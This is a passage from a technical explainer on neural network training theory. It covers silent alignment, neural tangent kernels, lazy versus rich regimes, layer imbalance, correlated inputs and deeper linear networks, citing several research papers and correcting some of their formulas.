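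This cosine can be low even when alignment succeeds. For a linear network trained on P whitened examples, the limit is 2/√(P + 3), by the same calculation as for D input directions. With 1,000 examples, the cosine can rise only from 0.032 to 0.063. The relevant test is whether it stops changing before the loss falls, so the paper's plots show the predicted maximum for a linear network next to the measured curve.

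In another experiment, they trained ReLU networks of several depths on 3,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 7,000 others. Alignment again came early, and only the final NTK, not the initial one, matched the test outputs.

The most realistic architecture was a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. It had eight trainable layers and was trained on 100 whitened images from two CIFAR-10 classes. Training used Adam, an optimizer that adapts each weight's learning rate, with a base learning rate of 0.00001. The alignment had stabilized by the time the kernel began to grow substantially, and the final NTK's predictions correlated strongly with the network's. In deeper versions, the alignment was close to its final value when the kernel had reached 10 percent of its final size.

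Two details weaken the Wide-ResNet result. First, the initial weights were small in most layers (scale σ = 0.3), but the first layer used σ = 6.0 because a small first layer made training less stable and worsened the alignment. Second, Adam's changing learning rates alter the kernel that drives training, but the experiment used the ordinary NTK because the available software could not compute the altered one.

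These tests all used two classes and at most 3,000 training images, which were whitened to remove the correlations that natural images have. Without whitening, the Wide-ResNet's loss fell considerably before its kernel was fully aligned, and the final NTK predicted the network's outputs less accurately. The same weakening appeared in a two-layer ReLU network with partly whitened images.

### Later tests

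In their 2024 experiments with different values of γ, Atanasov and colleagues also looked for silent alignment in nonlinear networks trained on unwhitened image datasets. At large γ, the alignment between the last hidden layer's kernel and the class labels rose during the long plateau. They concluded that silent alignment occurs in a much broader class of realistic settings than the 2021 experiments had covered.

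These measurements used the feature kernel of the last hidden layer, not the NTK. In the linear theory, the feature kernel's cosine can approach 1, so a large rise is easy to see, but the rise comes early only when γb⋆ is well above √D. One would therefore expect an early rise at the large values of γ in these experiments, which go up to 100,000. A rise during the plateau is still weaker evidence than the 2021 tests on whitened data, because the network is a kernel regression with its final NTK only if the NTK has also stopped changing shape before the loss falls.

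Martin and colleagues (2026) tested the two time scales more directly by simulating linear networks with 500 inputs and 500 outputs. They measured the distance between the input directions that the network's map responds to and those it responds to at the end of training, rather than a kernel cosine. As they made the initial weights smaller, the curves for this distance approached a single curve in ordinary time, while the loss stayed at its initial value for longer. The loss curves approached a single curve when they divided time by log(1/ρ).

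Their proof assumes whitened inputs, but they expect early alignment without whitening too. While the weights are small, the input covariance enters the equations only through terms that vanish as the initial weights shrink, leaving the correlation between inputs and targets. For correlated inputs, this correlation points along Σβ⋆, which is generally not the target direction. The network can therefore align early with this direction and still have to turn again while the loss is falling.

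## How does this result relate to other theories of linear networks?

The infinitely wide network is solvable because random weights have predictable averages and their contributions to the output cancel. Exact solutions for finite width usually rely on special starting weights or special data. These starting weights differ mainly in the imbalance between the two layers, which gradient flow keeps constant throughout training.

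### The conserved difference between layers

As in the analysis of silent alignment, for any two neurons i and j the difference

Λᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ − wᵢ·wⱼ

never changes. These numbers form an N×N matrix, the imbalance matrix Λ. The law also holds in deeper linear networks, for every pair of adjacent layers. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, used it to study how layers come to match each other.

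A network is balanced if Λ is zero. With one output, this means every neuron's input weights are wᵢ = aᵢv, where the unit vector v is the same for all neurons. The hidden layer of a balanced network therefore computes only one feature, v·x, however many neurons it has.

A wide Gaussian network is not balanced in this sense, even if both layers have the same variance. With 100 input coordinates and weights of variance one, the diagonal entries aᵢ² − |wᵢ|² average −99, and the off-diagonal entries typically have magnitude around 10. Results about balanced networks therefore don't automatically apply to it.

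### Exact solutions at finite width

Kenji Fukumizu solved the balanced case with whitened inputs in 1998, and Salma Tarmoun and colleagues extended the solution in 2021 to an imbalance matrix proportional to the identity, according to the history in Martin and colleagues. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* used balanced weights that already point along the target's own directions. Each direction then learns separately. For one output, with small initial weights and no factor γ, the equation is

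db/dτ = 2|b|(b⋆ − b).

For positive b, this is the logistic equation that the wide network approaches in its rich limit. But a network that starts at a negative b climbs only to zero and stays there. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024) point out in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* that if the initial signs are random, each direction has an even chance of getting stuck. The wide network avoids this because its kernel is already 2 at b = 0.

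*From Lazy to Rich* covers imbalance matrices of the form Λ = λI for any number λ. This condition excludes most wide networks. With one output, Λ has at most one positive eigenvalue, from the output weights, and at most D negative ones, from the input weights. All N eigenvalues of λI equal λ, so λ can only be zero when N exceeds D. The paper's initialization code rejects a hidden layer larger than both the input and the output unless λ is zero.

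In *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, Varre, Vladarean and colleagues found a kind of unbalanced starting point that works at any width from D upward. All output weights start at zero, and the input weights satisfy Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ = 2ρI (the paper writes γ for ρ), so they are equally strong in every direction. With one output, the summed squared input weight ends at ρ + √(ρ² + b⋆²) along the learned direction and stays at 2ρ in every other direction. An infinitely wide network whose output weights start at zero reaches the same result, up to scale factors.

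Their result about the end of training doesn't need whitened inputs. When many predictors fit the training set, the network always ends at the shortest one, whatever the value of ρ. The weights themselves do depend on ρ. Among all pairs of layers that fit the data, training selects a pair that minimizes

½|W₂|² + ½|W₁|² − ρ log det(W₁W₁ᵀ),

where W₁ holds the input weights and W₂ the output weights. The last term favours hidden layers that respond to every input direction, and it fades as ρ goes to zero. In that limit, the hidden layer of a one-output network has rank one. So the initial scale affects the features without affecting the final function.

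Varre and colleagues tested this with 200 neurons, ten input coordinates, three outputs and five training examples. When training started from ρ = 0.0001, only three directions of the hidden layer ended with substantial weight, compared with all ten when it started from ρ = 1. In a separate experiment with one output, they added random noise to the labels during training, and the weights outside the learned direction shrank, whereas gradient flow without noise leaves them unchanged.

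Xu and Ziyin (2025), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, placed no restriction on the starting weights or the width. They required instead that all inputs lie on a single line through the origin. In their solution, the square of the learning speed is a sum of two terms, one set by the initial weights and the other by the target. The wide network has the same structure, because its predictor moves along a single line. Its final kernel value satisfies

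m∞² = 4 + 4γ²b⋆²,

where the 4 comes from the initial weights and 4γ²b⋆² from feature learning. The two contributions are equal at γb⋆ = 1.

The conditions for each exact solution are as follows.

| Theory | Starting weights | Width | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukumizu | Balanced | Finite | Whitened |
| *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* | Balanced and along the target's directions | Finite | Whitened |
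| *From Lazy to Rich* | Λ = λI | At most the larger of input and output dimension, unless λ = 0 | Whitened |
| Varre and colleagues | Zero output weights, orthogonal input weights | D or more | Whitened for the full path, any for the endpoint |
| *Get rich quick*, main model | Almost any | One neuron | Whitened for the full path |
| Xu and Ziyin | Any | Any | On one line |
| Bordelon and Pehlevan | Independent and random | Infinite | Whitened |

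### Unequal variances in a wide network

The infinite-width solution extends easily to layers of different sizes. Suppose the output weights start with variance σₐ² and the input weights with variance σ_w². The initial predictor is still zero, and the initial kernel is

M(0) = (σₐ² + σ_w²) I.

The two matrix equations need only β(0) and M(0), so everything they determine can depend on the variances only through the sum S = σₐ² + σ_w². In particular, the equations for b and m don't change, and their conserved quantity becomes

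m² − 4γ²b² = S².

We can check this by following the layers separately. Training raises ⟨a²⟩ and the mean squared input weight along the target, ⟨w_u²⟩, by the same amount, G, so m = S + 2G. The eigenvalue of M in every off-target direction is ⟨a²⟩ + σ_w² = S + G = (S + m)/2, so both eigenvalues depend only on S and m.

The split between σₐ² and σ_w² does affect the layers themselves. The table gives the weights at the end of training for γ = 10, b⋆ = 1 and S = 2. The last column is the cosine between the feature kernel ⟨wwᵀ⟩ and the target in 100 dimensions.

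| σₐ² | σ_w² | Final ⟨a²⟩ | Final ⟨w_u²⟩ | Off-target mean squared input weight | Feature-kernel cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11.05 | 9.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.05 | 10.05 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.05 | 11.05 | 2 | 0.49 |

All three networks learn half of the target at t = 0.145 and end with an M whose eigenvalue is 20.1 along the target and 11.05 elsewhere. They cannot be told apart by their outputs, even though their hidden layers are very different.

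The split also determines which layer changes more in lazy training, because each layer changes at a rate proportional to the size of the other's weights. If the output weights start large and the input weights start near zero, almost all of the change is in the input weights, and vice versa.

High feature-kernel alignment does not prove that training is rich unless we also know how the input weights started. For example, when γ = 0.1, b⋆ = 1, σₐ² = 2 and σ_w² = 0, the on-target kernel value rises by only 0.5 percent, so training is lazy by any reasonable standard. But the input weights start at zero and move only along the target, so the feature kernel has a cosine of exactly 1 as soon as training begins.

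As with equal variances, changing S is equivalent to changing γ and rescaling time. Using separate learning rates ηₐ and η_w for the two layers has a similar effect, replacing S with η_wσₐ² + ηₐσ_w² and γ² with ηₐη_wγ².

### Why unbalanced layers make a single neuron lazy

At first sight, this contradicts *Get rich quick*, which found that in linear networks, only balanced layers give rapid feature learning. Its main model is a single neuron, f(x) = a w·x, with the conserved imbalance δ = a² − |w|². The paper writes the neuron's kernel matrix in terms of β and δ. For equal learning rates and κ = √(δ² + 4|β|²), the matrix is

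M = ½(κ + δ) I + ½(κ − δ) ββᵀ/|β|².

The kernel has eigenvalue κ in the direction of β and ½(κ + δ) in every direction orthogonal to β. These are the eigenvalues of the wide network's kernel, with δ in place of S and β in place of γβ. The match is exact because the two matrix equations hold at any width. One neuron with a = √2 and w = 0 has β = 0 and M = 2I, so with the output factor 1/γ it has the same learning curve as the infinitely wide Gaussian network, in any number of dimensions. Its feature kernel is different because it starts at zero instead of the identity.

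The wide network therefore behaves like a single neuron whose output weight is larger than its input weights, even if the network's own output weights start at zero. *Get rich quick* calls a neuron with positive δ "upstream", because its input weights learn faster, and one with negative δ "downstream".

How a strongly downstream neuron learns depends on the number of neurons in the network. A single neuron with a = 0 and large input weights w has the kernel wwᵀ, which acts only along w, so it quickly fits the part of the target in that direction. Then w has to turn toward the target, at a rate of about b⋆²/|δ|. With b⋆ = 1 and δ = −100, the turn takes on the order of 100 units of time. *Get rich quick* calls this a delayed rich regime. A wide network has input weights in every direction, so its kernel already acts along the target direction and the weights don't need to turn. This agrees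 with the paper's analysis of many neurons, which finds that with one output and at least as many neurons as input coordinates, strong imbalance of either sign makes training lazy. With fewer neurons than input coordinates, only strong positive imbalance does.

The other part of the apparent contradiction comes from what the comparisons hold fixed. *Get rich quick* compares neurons with the same initial predictor but different imbalances. If the initial predictor has length 0.01, a balanced neuron has a = |w| = 0.1 and an initial kernel value of 0.02 along β, while a neuron with δ = 10 has a ≈ 3.16, |w| ≈ 0.003 and an initial kernel value of 10. To reach a target of length 1 in the same direction, the kernel value has to grow a hundredfold for the balanced neuron but only 2 percent for the unbalanced one.

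The unbalanced neuron is lazy because its initial kernel is large. A single neuron can have a large kernel and a small output only if the weights in one layer are much larger than those in the other, whereas a wide network can have both at any ratio of layer sizes because its neurons' outputs cancel. In linear networks, the initial kernel therefore determines how rich training will be, and imbalance between the layers is one way to change that kernel.

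A large initial kernel also guarantees fast learning. In the wide network, m never drops below S, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2St). *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives a similar guarantee at finite width, but its rate uses a measure of the imbalance instead of S and has an eigenvalue of the input covariance as an extra factor.

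The split of scale between the layers does matter in nonlinear networks. *Get rich quick* trained wide ReLU networks on data from a narrower ReLU network. When the overall scale was small, networks with larger output weights quickly turned their input weights toward the narrower network's directions and reached the lowest test error. Networks with larger input weights showed no such alignment. Turning a ReLU neuron's input weights changes the set of inputs that activate it, which changes the NTK even if the weights barely move. A linear neuron responds to every input, so turning its weights has no such effect.

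### Lazy and active directions in the same network

Tu and colleagues started from independent Gaussian weights, as in the wide theory, but allowed several outputs and a finite width. Let A be the matrix that maps inputs to outputs, and let each weight have variance σ², with no output factor. They showed that the products of each layer's weights stay close to functions of A alone:

W₁ᵀW₁ ≈ √(AᵀA + σ⁴N² I),  W₂W₂ᵀ ≈ √(AAᵀ + σ⁴N² I).

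The square root here is a matrix square root, which acts on each eigenvalue separately, so the learning speed in any direction depends on how σ²N compares with the current strength s of the map A in that direction (its singular value). When s is much smaller than σ²N, the speed is constant and the direction is lazy, and when s is much larger, the speed is proportional to s and the direction is active.

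With one output, σ²N corresponds to 1/γ and s to b. The formulas give kernel eigenvalues proportional to 2√(1 + γ²b²) along the target and 1 + √(1 + γ²b²) elsewhere, exactly as in the infinite-width solution. The target direction becomes active at about b = 1/γ. For γ = 100 and b⋆ = 1, this happens when the network has learned 1 percent of the target. The off-target directions never become active because the network learns nothing in them, so "lazy" and "rich" describe individual directions better than whole networks.

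When there are at least as many inputs as outputs, the formulas' relative error in each product is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(D/N) throughout training. This error is small if the network is much wider than its input dimension, though it doesn't vanish at finite width. Tu and colleagues' simulations also agreed well with the formulas for networks narrower than the input, a case the theorem does not cover.

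One application of the result is to a network that learns a low-rank d×d matrix from a noisy copy. The signal has a few singular values of order d, and the noise has many of order √d or less. If σ²N is much larger than d, every direction stays lazy and the network fits the noise as fast as the signal. If σ²N is much smaller than d, the signal directions become active first and finish learning while the noise directions have barely moved. Stopping at that point recovers the signal, but training for longer fits the noise too. Going further into the active regime lowers the minimum test error but increases the time needed to reach it.

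The same calculation suggests why lazy training is hard to find in practice. σ must be small enough to keep the network's initial output from being too large. Under that limit, a fully lazy network needs a width above roughly d² (a million neurons for d = 1,000) to learn a low-rank matrix.

### Alignment between layers is not kernel alignment

Many papers on linear networks describe layers that align with each other in the space of neurons. With one output, the two layers align if the vector of output weights (a₁, …, a_N) is parallel to the hidden layer's strongest pattern of activity. Kernel alignment, by contrast, compares a kernel with the target in the space of inputs or examples.

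The layers can be aligned with each other without the kernel being aligned with the target, and vice versa. Suppose a network has two neurons, two input coordinates and the target (1, 0). If both neurons have output weight a = 1 and input weights w = (0, 1), the layers are perfectly aligned, but the kernel M has eigenvalue 1 along the target and 2 along the other axis. If instead both neurons have w = (1, 0) and their output weights are 1 and −1, the feature kernel is perfectly aligned with the target, but the layers are orthogonal and the output is zero.

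Ji and Telgarsky proved that layers align completely in classification problems where a linear function can separate the two classes. They assumed a loss that keeps decreasing as the outputs grow, such as the logistic loss, so the weights grow without limit. The imbalance between adjacent layers stays at its initial value, so it becomes negligible compared with the weights. In the limit, each normalized weight matrix has rank one, and its input direction matches the output direction of the layer before it. For the logistic loss, they also showed that the predictor's direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin.

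With squared error and a finite target, the weights stop growing, so the initial imbalance never becomes negligible. In the wide network with γb⋆ = 10, the correlation between output weights and on-target input weights ends at 0.995. But in 100 dimensions, the on-target weights account for only about 9 percent of the squared input weights and the frozen off-target weights for the other 91 percent, so the hidden layer is far from rank one.

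Xu and Ziyin measured the alignment between layers for data on a line, using the cosine between the vectors of input and output weights. They found that it either rises throughout training, falls throughout or stays constant. It rises if the initial output is below the target, because better-aligned layers produce a larger output. If the initial output is above the target, the network learns partly by reducing the alignment, which they call disalignment. The wide Gaussian network starts with an output of zero, so for a positive target its alignment can only rise.

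For several inputs, Xu and Ziyin used the ratio ‖W₂W₁‖/(‖W₂‖‖W₁‖), which includes the off-target weights. In the example with γb⋆ = 10 and 100 dimensions, this ratio ends at 0.30, even though the on-target correlation is 0.995. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, the ratio between consecutive layers rose during training unless the initial weights were large. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with initial weights of different sizes. Every version fitted the training data perfectly, but those with larger initial weights had lower test accuracy.

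### Where kernel alignment comes from

Nello Cristianini and colleagues introduced kernel alignment in 2001 to measure how well a kernel suits a classification task. Their score is the cosine defined earlier, with the labels as the target. In 2012, Corinna Cortes, Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh proposed a version that first subtracts the mean of the kernel's features. The difference matters when the classes differ in size. For example, a kernel that equals 1 for every pair of examples carries no information about them, but its original score is 0.64 if 90 percent of the labels are +1 and the rest are −1. Centering reduces this kernel to zero. For the linear network, the two versions agree over the whole input distribution because the inputs have mean zero.

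Researchers later applied the idea to kernels that change during training. Haozhe Shan and Blake Bordelon summarize two of these studies in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*. Stanislav Fort and colleagues (2020) found that the NTK changes quickly early in training and is nearly constant afterwards. Aristide Baratin and colleagues (2021) found that the NTK's eigenvectors turn toward directions relevant to the task during the early phase.

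Shan and Bordelon first asked whether alignment itself speeds up learning. They trained a ReLU network with 500 neurons in each hidden layer to tell odd digits from even ones, and compared it with gradient descent using the network's initial kernel. The network learned faster even after they scaled the initial kernel up to the size of the final one, so the change in the kernel's shape must have contributed to the speedup.

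Their toy model describes a kernel that changes in order to speed up learning. Let K be the kernel on the training examples and Δ the vector of errors. At every step, gradient descent reduces the errors, and a second gradient step changes the kernel's features so as to lower the next loss. In continuous time this gives

dΔ/dt = −KΔ,  dK/dt = g(KΔΔᵀ + ΔΔᵀK),

where g sets how fast the features change. Differentiating shows that K + gΔΔᵀ is constant. If the outputs start at zero, the errors start at y and end at zero, so the final kernel is

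K∞ = K₀ + g yyᵀ.

The kernel has gained a term that points exactly along the targets, and nothing else has changed.

The two-layer linear network differs from the toy model in two ways. First, the toy kernel changes immediately, while the network's kernel can't change until the network has learned something. With K₀ = 2I, a target vector of length one and g = 10, the toy kernel completes 75 percent of its growth by the time the model has learned half of the target, compared with 45 percent for the network with γ = 10. Second, the toy kernel grows only along the target. Its final eigenvalue in that direction is 6 times the others, and a larger g would raise this ratio without limit, but the network's ratio stays below 2. The toy model explains why alignment is useful but overstates how far the NTK of a two-layer linear network can align. Shan and Bordelon presented it to show the benefit of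 alignment, not to describe how the kernel evolves.

They treated linear networks separately, for small initial weights and any number L of hidden layers. The conserved differences force every weight matrix to have rank one and the same size, and the first layer ends up along the target. The final kernel is then proportional to

xᵀ(I + L uuᵀ)x′.

 

The paper gives the kernel's overall factor as the weight size to the power 2L − 2, but the power should be 2L. Differentiating with respect to one of the L + 1 layers leaves L factors of the weight size, and the kernel multiplies two such derivatives. With one hidden layer (L = 1), the printed power would make the kernel's size constant, but it has to grow from nearly zero. The error doesn't affect the kernel's shape. For L = 1, the eigenvalue along the target is twice the others, which agrees with the rich limit of the wide network.

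Shan and Bordelon also split the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network into two parts, one from training the output weights and one from training the input weights. They assumed orthogonal inputs, random labels, and neurons that never switch on or off for any example. Under these assumptions, the output-weight part grows much faster along the labels than in other directions, while the input-weight part grows equally in all directions. The linear network's kernel splits in the same way. In simulations of ReLU networks, the two parts behaved as predicted.

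## What changes with correlated inputs, several outputs or more layers?

The reduction to b and m assumed uncorrelated inputs, a single output and two layers of weights. If we drop any one of these assumptions, part of the reduction still holds. With correlated inputs, the predictor leaves the target line but still determines the kernel. With several outputs, each independent part of the target has its own b and m. In a deeper network, the predictor stays on the target line, but its speed depends on the history of training.

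### Correlated inputs

As noted earlier, inputs with covariance Σ change the vector that drives the weights to

g = Σ(β⋆ − β)

The derivation of the two matrix equations works for any driving vector, so they become

dβ/dt = M Σ(β⋆ − β),

dM/dt = γ²(βgᵀ + gβᵀ) + 2γ²(β·g) I.

In 2022, Bordelon and Pehlevan gave the corresponding equations for a fixed set of examples, where the inner products between examples replace Σ.

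These equations track β and the whole matrix M, but for a wide random network β alone is enough. The earlier match with a single neuron that starts from a = √2 and w = 0 holds for any Σ, so β still fixes M:

M = (1 + c) I + (c − 1) ββᵀ/|β|², with c = √(1 + γ²|β|²).

The eigenvalues are 2c and 1 + c, as for whitened inputs. But the larger one now corresponds to the predictor's direction, which is generally not the target direction.

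Early in training β ≈ 2tΣβ⋆, so the kernel first grows along Σβ⋆. If the inputs vary in every direction, the kernel then turns toward β⋆, and training ends with β = β⋆ and the same kernel as for whitened inputs. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* found the same two stages for small initial weights. Its formula for the early kernel divides the term along Σβ⋆ by the length of Σβ⋆, but it should divide by the squared length.

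Take the earlier example with variances 4 and 1 and the target (1, 1). The target lies at 45 degrees to the first axis, while Σβ⋆ = (4, 1) lies at 14 degrees. A numerical solution for very small initial weights gives:

| Loss remaining | Predictor | Angle of the kernel's strongest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | near (0, 0) | 14° |
| 35% | (0.50, 0.15) | 16° |
| 11% | (0.84, 0.31) | 20° |
| 5% | (1.00, 0.51) | 27° |
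| 0% | (1, 1) | 45° |

The kernel has to turn by 31 degrees, and more than half of that turn happens while the last 5 percent of the loss disappears. The first coordinate overshoots its target by about 2 percent before coming back, because the remaining error in the second coordinate keeps pushing it through M's off-diagonal entries.

A lazy network can't overshoot in this way because its coordinates follow 1 − e^(−8t) and 1 − e^(−2t) independently. It also learns the high-variance coordinate sooner, but with a smaller gap. When the first coordinate has reached 0.84, the second is at 0.37, compared with 0.31 in the rich network. Feature learning widens the gap because it strengthens the kernel along the predictor's current direction, which is still close to the first axis.

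With correlated inputs, silent alignment fails because the kernel changes shape while the loss falls. The final function of a linear network doesn't reveal this failure, because training from small initial weights leads to the minimum-norm predictor that fits the examples, whatever their covariance. A test based on the final function therefore needs a nonlinear network, as it does with whitened inputs.

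### Partly whitened images

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan ran this test in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes and raised every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to a power p between 0 and 1. Setting p = 1 leaves the images unchanged, and p near 0 whitens them almost completely. If the largest variance is 10,000 times the smallest, p = 0.5 reduces that ratio to 100 and p = 0.25 reduces it to 10.

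They then trained a two-layer ReLU network with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.005. On nearly white images, the kernel's alignment with the labels quickly reached its final value, and regression with the final NTK reproduced the network's outputs well. With stronger correlations, the loss fell on many time scales instead of along a single S-shaped curve, and the alignment kept changing as the loss fell. The final NTK then described the network less well, but still much better than the initial NTK did, even on the most correlated images.

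The kernel-regression result weakens gradually as correlations grow. The experiment can't show how much correlation is too much in general, because it used one architecture and one small dataset.

### Inputs with a power-law spectrum

Correlations also change how feature learning affects training speed. Suppose that the input variances fall off as a power of their rank, as they roughly do in many natural datasets, and that the loss of a lazy network falls as t^(−r). Tasks with small r are hard, because much of the target lies in directions of low variance. In their 2025 paper, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that very wide networks with feature learning follow

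loss ∝ t^(−2r/(1+r)) for r < 1, and loss ∝ t^(−r) for r ≥ 1.

When r = 0.5, reducing the loss tenfold requires training a lazy network 100 times as long, but a rich one only about 32 times as long.

The formula for M explains the exponent in two-layer networks. Let T = ∫c dt be the accumulated size of the kernel. When it reaches a given T, the network has learned roughly those directions whose variance exceeds 1/T, and the loss has fallen to about T^(−r). For r < 1, the target's components grow so large in low-variance directions that |β⋆| is infinite. The predictor's norm therefore keeps growing as T^((1−r)/2), and the kernel grows with it. Setting dT/dt proportional to this norm gives T ∝ t^(2/(1+r)), so the loss falls as t^(−2r/(1+r)), which is the exponent above. For r > 1, the target has finite norm, the kernel levels off, and feature learning changes only the prefactor.

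### Several outputs

Return to whitened inputs, and let the network have several outputs. Each neuron now has a vector aᵢ of output weights, and the target is a matrix B⋆. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of modes,

B⋆ = Σₖ b⋆ₖ zₖuₖᵀ.

Mode k responds to one input direction uₖ and produces an output along zₖ, with strength b⋆ₖ. The input directions of different modes are perpendicular, and so are their output directions.

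Let B be the matrix that the network computes and R = B⋆ − B its error. Averaging over neurons as before gives

dB/dt = R⟨wwᵀ⟩ + ⟨aaᵀ⟩R.

At infinite width, with fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, both averages start as the identity matrix and B starts at zero. Nothing then couples one mode to another. If bₖ is the learned strength of mode k and mₖ the kernel's eigenvalue for it, they obey

dbₖ/dt = mₖ(b⋆ₖ − bₖ), dmₖ/dt = 4γ²bₖ(b⋆ₖ − bₖ).

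These are the single-output equations with b⋆ₖ in place of b⋆, so the two-number solution applies to each mode separately. Only the kernel's off-target part differs. Learning mode k raises the kernel for every input direction, but only for outputs along zₖ.

In the lazy limit all modes learn at the same rate, 2, regardless of strength. In the rich regime, a mode is half learned at about

t = ln(2γb⋆ₖ)/(2γb⋆ₖ),

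so strong modes come first. Take two modes with strengths 2 and 1. With γ = 100, the network has learned about 9 percent of the weaker mode when the stronger one is half learned. With γ = 10,000, it has learned only 1 percent. The stages therefore become distinct slowly as γ grows, and two modes of equal strength never separate.

Silent alignment becomes harder with several outputs, because the kernel has to finish turning toward the weakest mode before the loss begins to fall along the strongest. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* states the condition as

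1/b⋆min ≪ (1/b⋆max) ln(b⋆max/u₀²),

where u₀ is the initial size of the weights. The right-hand side should again be half as large, as in the single-output case. For strengths of 1 and 0.1, the corrected condition needs u₀² to be far below e^(−20), or about 2×10⁻⁹. A target with very unequal modes can easily break the condition in practice.

The paper also reports experiments with networks trained on ten-class whitened MNIST images. With two layers, alignment came early and the curves resembled those for a single output. In deeper networks, the loss fell in ten separate drops, one for each mode, and alignment no longer clearly preceded the drops.

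### When inputs, neurons and outputs grow together

Martin and colleagues studied targets with so many modes that their strengths form a continuous distribution. They let the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs go to infinity in fixed proportions, with fewer neurons than inputs. This differs from the infinite-width limit at fixed D, where neurons vastly outnumber inputs.

At fixed D, the random input weights cover every input direction equally, so the learned map has the target's directions from the start of training. A hidden layer with fewer neurons than inputs does not respond to some input directions, so training has to turn the directions it does respond to toward the target's.

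The theory assumes whitened inputs and a starting point where all output weights are zero and the neurons' input weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, each with squared length 2ρ. Martin and colleagues combined the closed-form solution of Fukumizu and of Tarmoun and colleagues with results on large random matrices to calculate the distribution of the map's singular values (the strengths of its modes) at every time. Their main results are for the limit where the network size first goes to infinity and then ρ goes to zero.

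At times of order one, the error is still almost the whole target, so the weights grow exponentially at rates set by the target's strengths. The part of the map along a target mode of strength x grows roughly as ρe^(2xt). By t = 3, a mode of strength 2 has grown about 400 times as much as a mode of strength 1, though both are still tiny if ρ is small enough. The map therefore turns toward the strong modes while the loss stays near its initial value.

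How quickly the turning finishes depends on the number of neurons. If the network has more neurons than the target has modes, the squared distance between the learned and final input directions shrinks exponentially, at a rate of twice the weakest mode's strength. If it has fewer, it can keep only the strongest modes. The squared distance then shrinks only as 1/t, because the network must separate modes just above the cutoff from modes of almost the same strength just below it.

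Learning takes times of order log(1/ρ). Write the time as t = s log(1/ρ). The exponential growth would then bring a mode of strength x to a size of about

ρe^(2xt) = ρ^(1−2xs).

For small ρ, a mode of strength s is negligible while x is below 1/(2s), and has reached its full strength and stopped growing once x is above that value. Stronger modes therefore appear earlier in training. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, a mode of strength 2 appears at about t = 4.6 and one of strength 0.35 at about t = 26.

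The remaining loss comes entirely from modes below the threshold, with no contribution from misaligned directions. When the number of modes is finite, the loss falls in steps, and the network spends a long time near a saddle between steps. Martin and colleagues simulated these steps with 24 and 96 inputs. As the number of modes grows, the steps merge into a smooth curve. A network with too few neurons stops learning once it has learned as many modes as it has neurons.

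The simulations with 500 inputs and 500 outputs mentioned earlier used a step size of 0.001. One set had 375 neurons and a target with 275 modes, and another had 275 neurons and a target with 450 modes. In both sets, the measured distances between directions closely followed the theory, apart from small finite-size differences, and the distributions of singular values matched too. A sharp moving threshold required ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, because the sharpness depends on log(1/ρ), which is only 92 even at this value. At ordinary initial scales, neighbouring modes therefore overlap considerably.

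Because of the threshold, early stopping effectively limits the rank of the learned map. This would improve predictions on new data if the strong modes were real structure and the weak ones noise, but the theory describes only how the network fits its training set. The theory also assumes that the number of outputs grows with the number of inputs, so it doesn't cover the single-output network.

### More layers with small initial weights

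From here on, L is the number of weight layers, so the network studied so far has L = 2. Suppose that a deeper network has one output and very small initial weights. As in Shan and Bordelon's analysis, every weight matrix then has rank one and the same size v. The predictor has length v^L and some direction r, and the kernel matrix is

M = v^(2L−2) [I + (L − 1) rrᵀ].

Training the first layer contributes the term with I, because the first layer receives the whole input. The other L − 1 layers receive only the feature r·x from the first layer, so training each one adds to the kernel only along r.

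With whitened inputs, r turns toward the target, and the NTK's final eigenvalue in that direction is L times the others, where L is the number of layers. In 100 dimensions, the final alignment is 0.20 for two layers, 0.37 for four and 0.71 for ten. The factor of 2 that limited the NTK's alignment is therefore specific to two-layer networks. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* confirmed the increase with depth in simulations on synthetic data and found the same pattern on 100 partly whitened CIFAR-10 images.

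Once the layers have aligned, the predictor's length b = v^L obeys

db/dτ = L b^(2−2/L) (b⋆ − b).

The paper writes the equation as dc/dt = c^(2−2/L)(s − c), with c for b and s for b⋆, and omits the factor L. With this factor, L = 2 gives back the logistic equation. If every layer starts with size v₀, integrating over the slow early part gives a learning time of about

τ ≈ 1/((L − 2) b⋆ v₀^(L−2)) for L > 2,

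which is L times shorter than the printed estimate but has the same power of v₀. For b⋆ = 1, the times to learn half of the target are:

| Weight layers | v₀ = 0.1 | v₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |

With three layers, the time small weights take to grow scales as a power of the inverse of their initial size, rather than logarithmically as in the two-layer case. In a two-layer network, each layer grows at a rate proportional to the other, so small weights grow exponentially. In a three-layer network, each layer grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so when all the weights are small, even the relative growth rate starts near zero.

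For L > 2, the alignment time also grows as v₀^(−(L−2)), so shrinking the initial weights no longer makes alignment arbitrarily early relative to learning. In simulations of three-layer networks with 30 inputs and 50 neurons per hidden layer, the first layer's cosine with the target still reached one half before the loss did at every initial scale tested.

If the kernel settles before the loss falls, the network is again a kernel regression with its final NTK, up to an error of order v₀^(2L−2) · v₀^(−(L−2)) = v₀^L. But no theorem guarantees that the kernel settles first in deep networks, and Martin and colleagues list a rigorous account of this ordering as an open problem.

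With power-law inputs, Bordelon and Pehlevan report that the improved exponent 2r/(1+r) is the same for deeper networks, and their simulations with four hidden layers agree. The two-layer estimate above doesn't explain this. The kernel of an L-layer network grows as |β|^(2−2/L) from small initial weights, so the same argument would give a different exponent for each depth.

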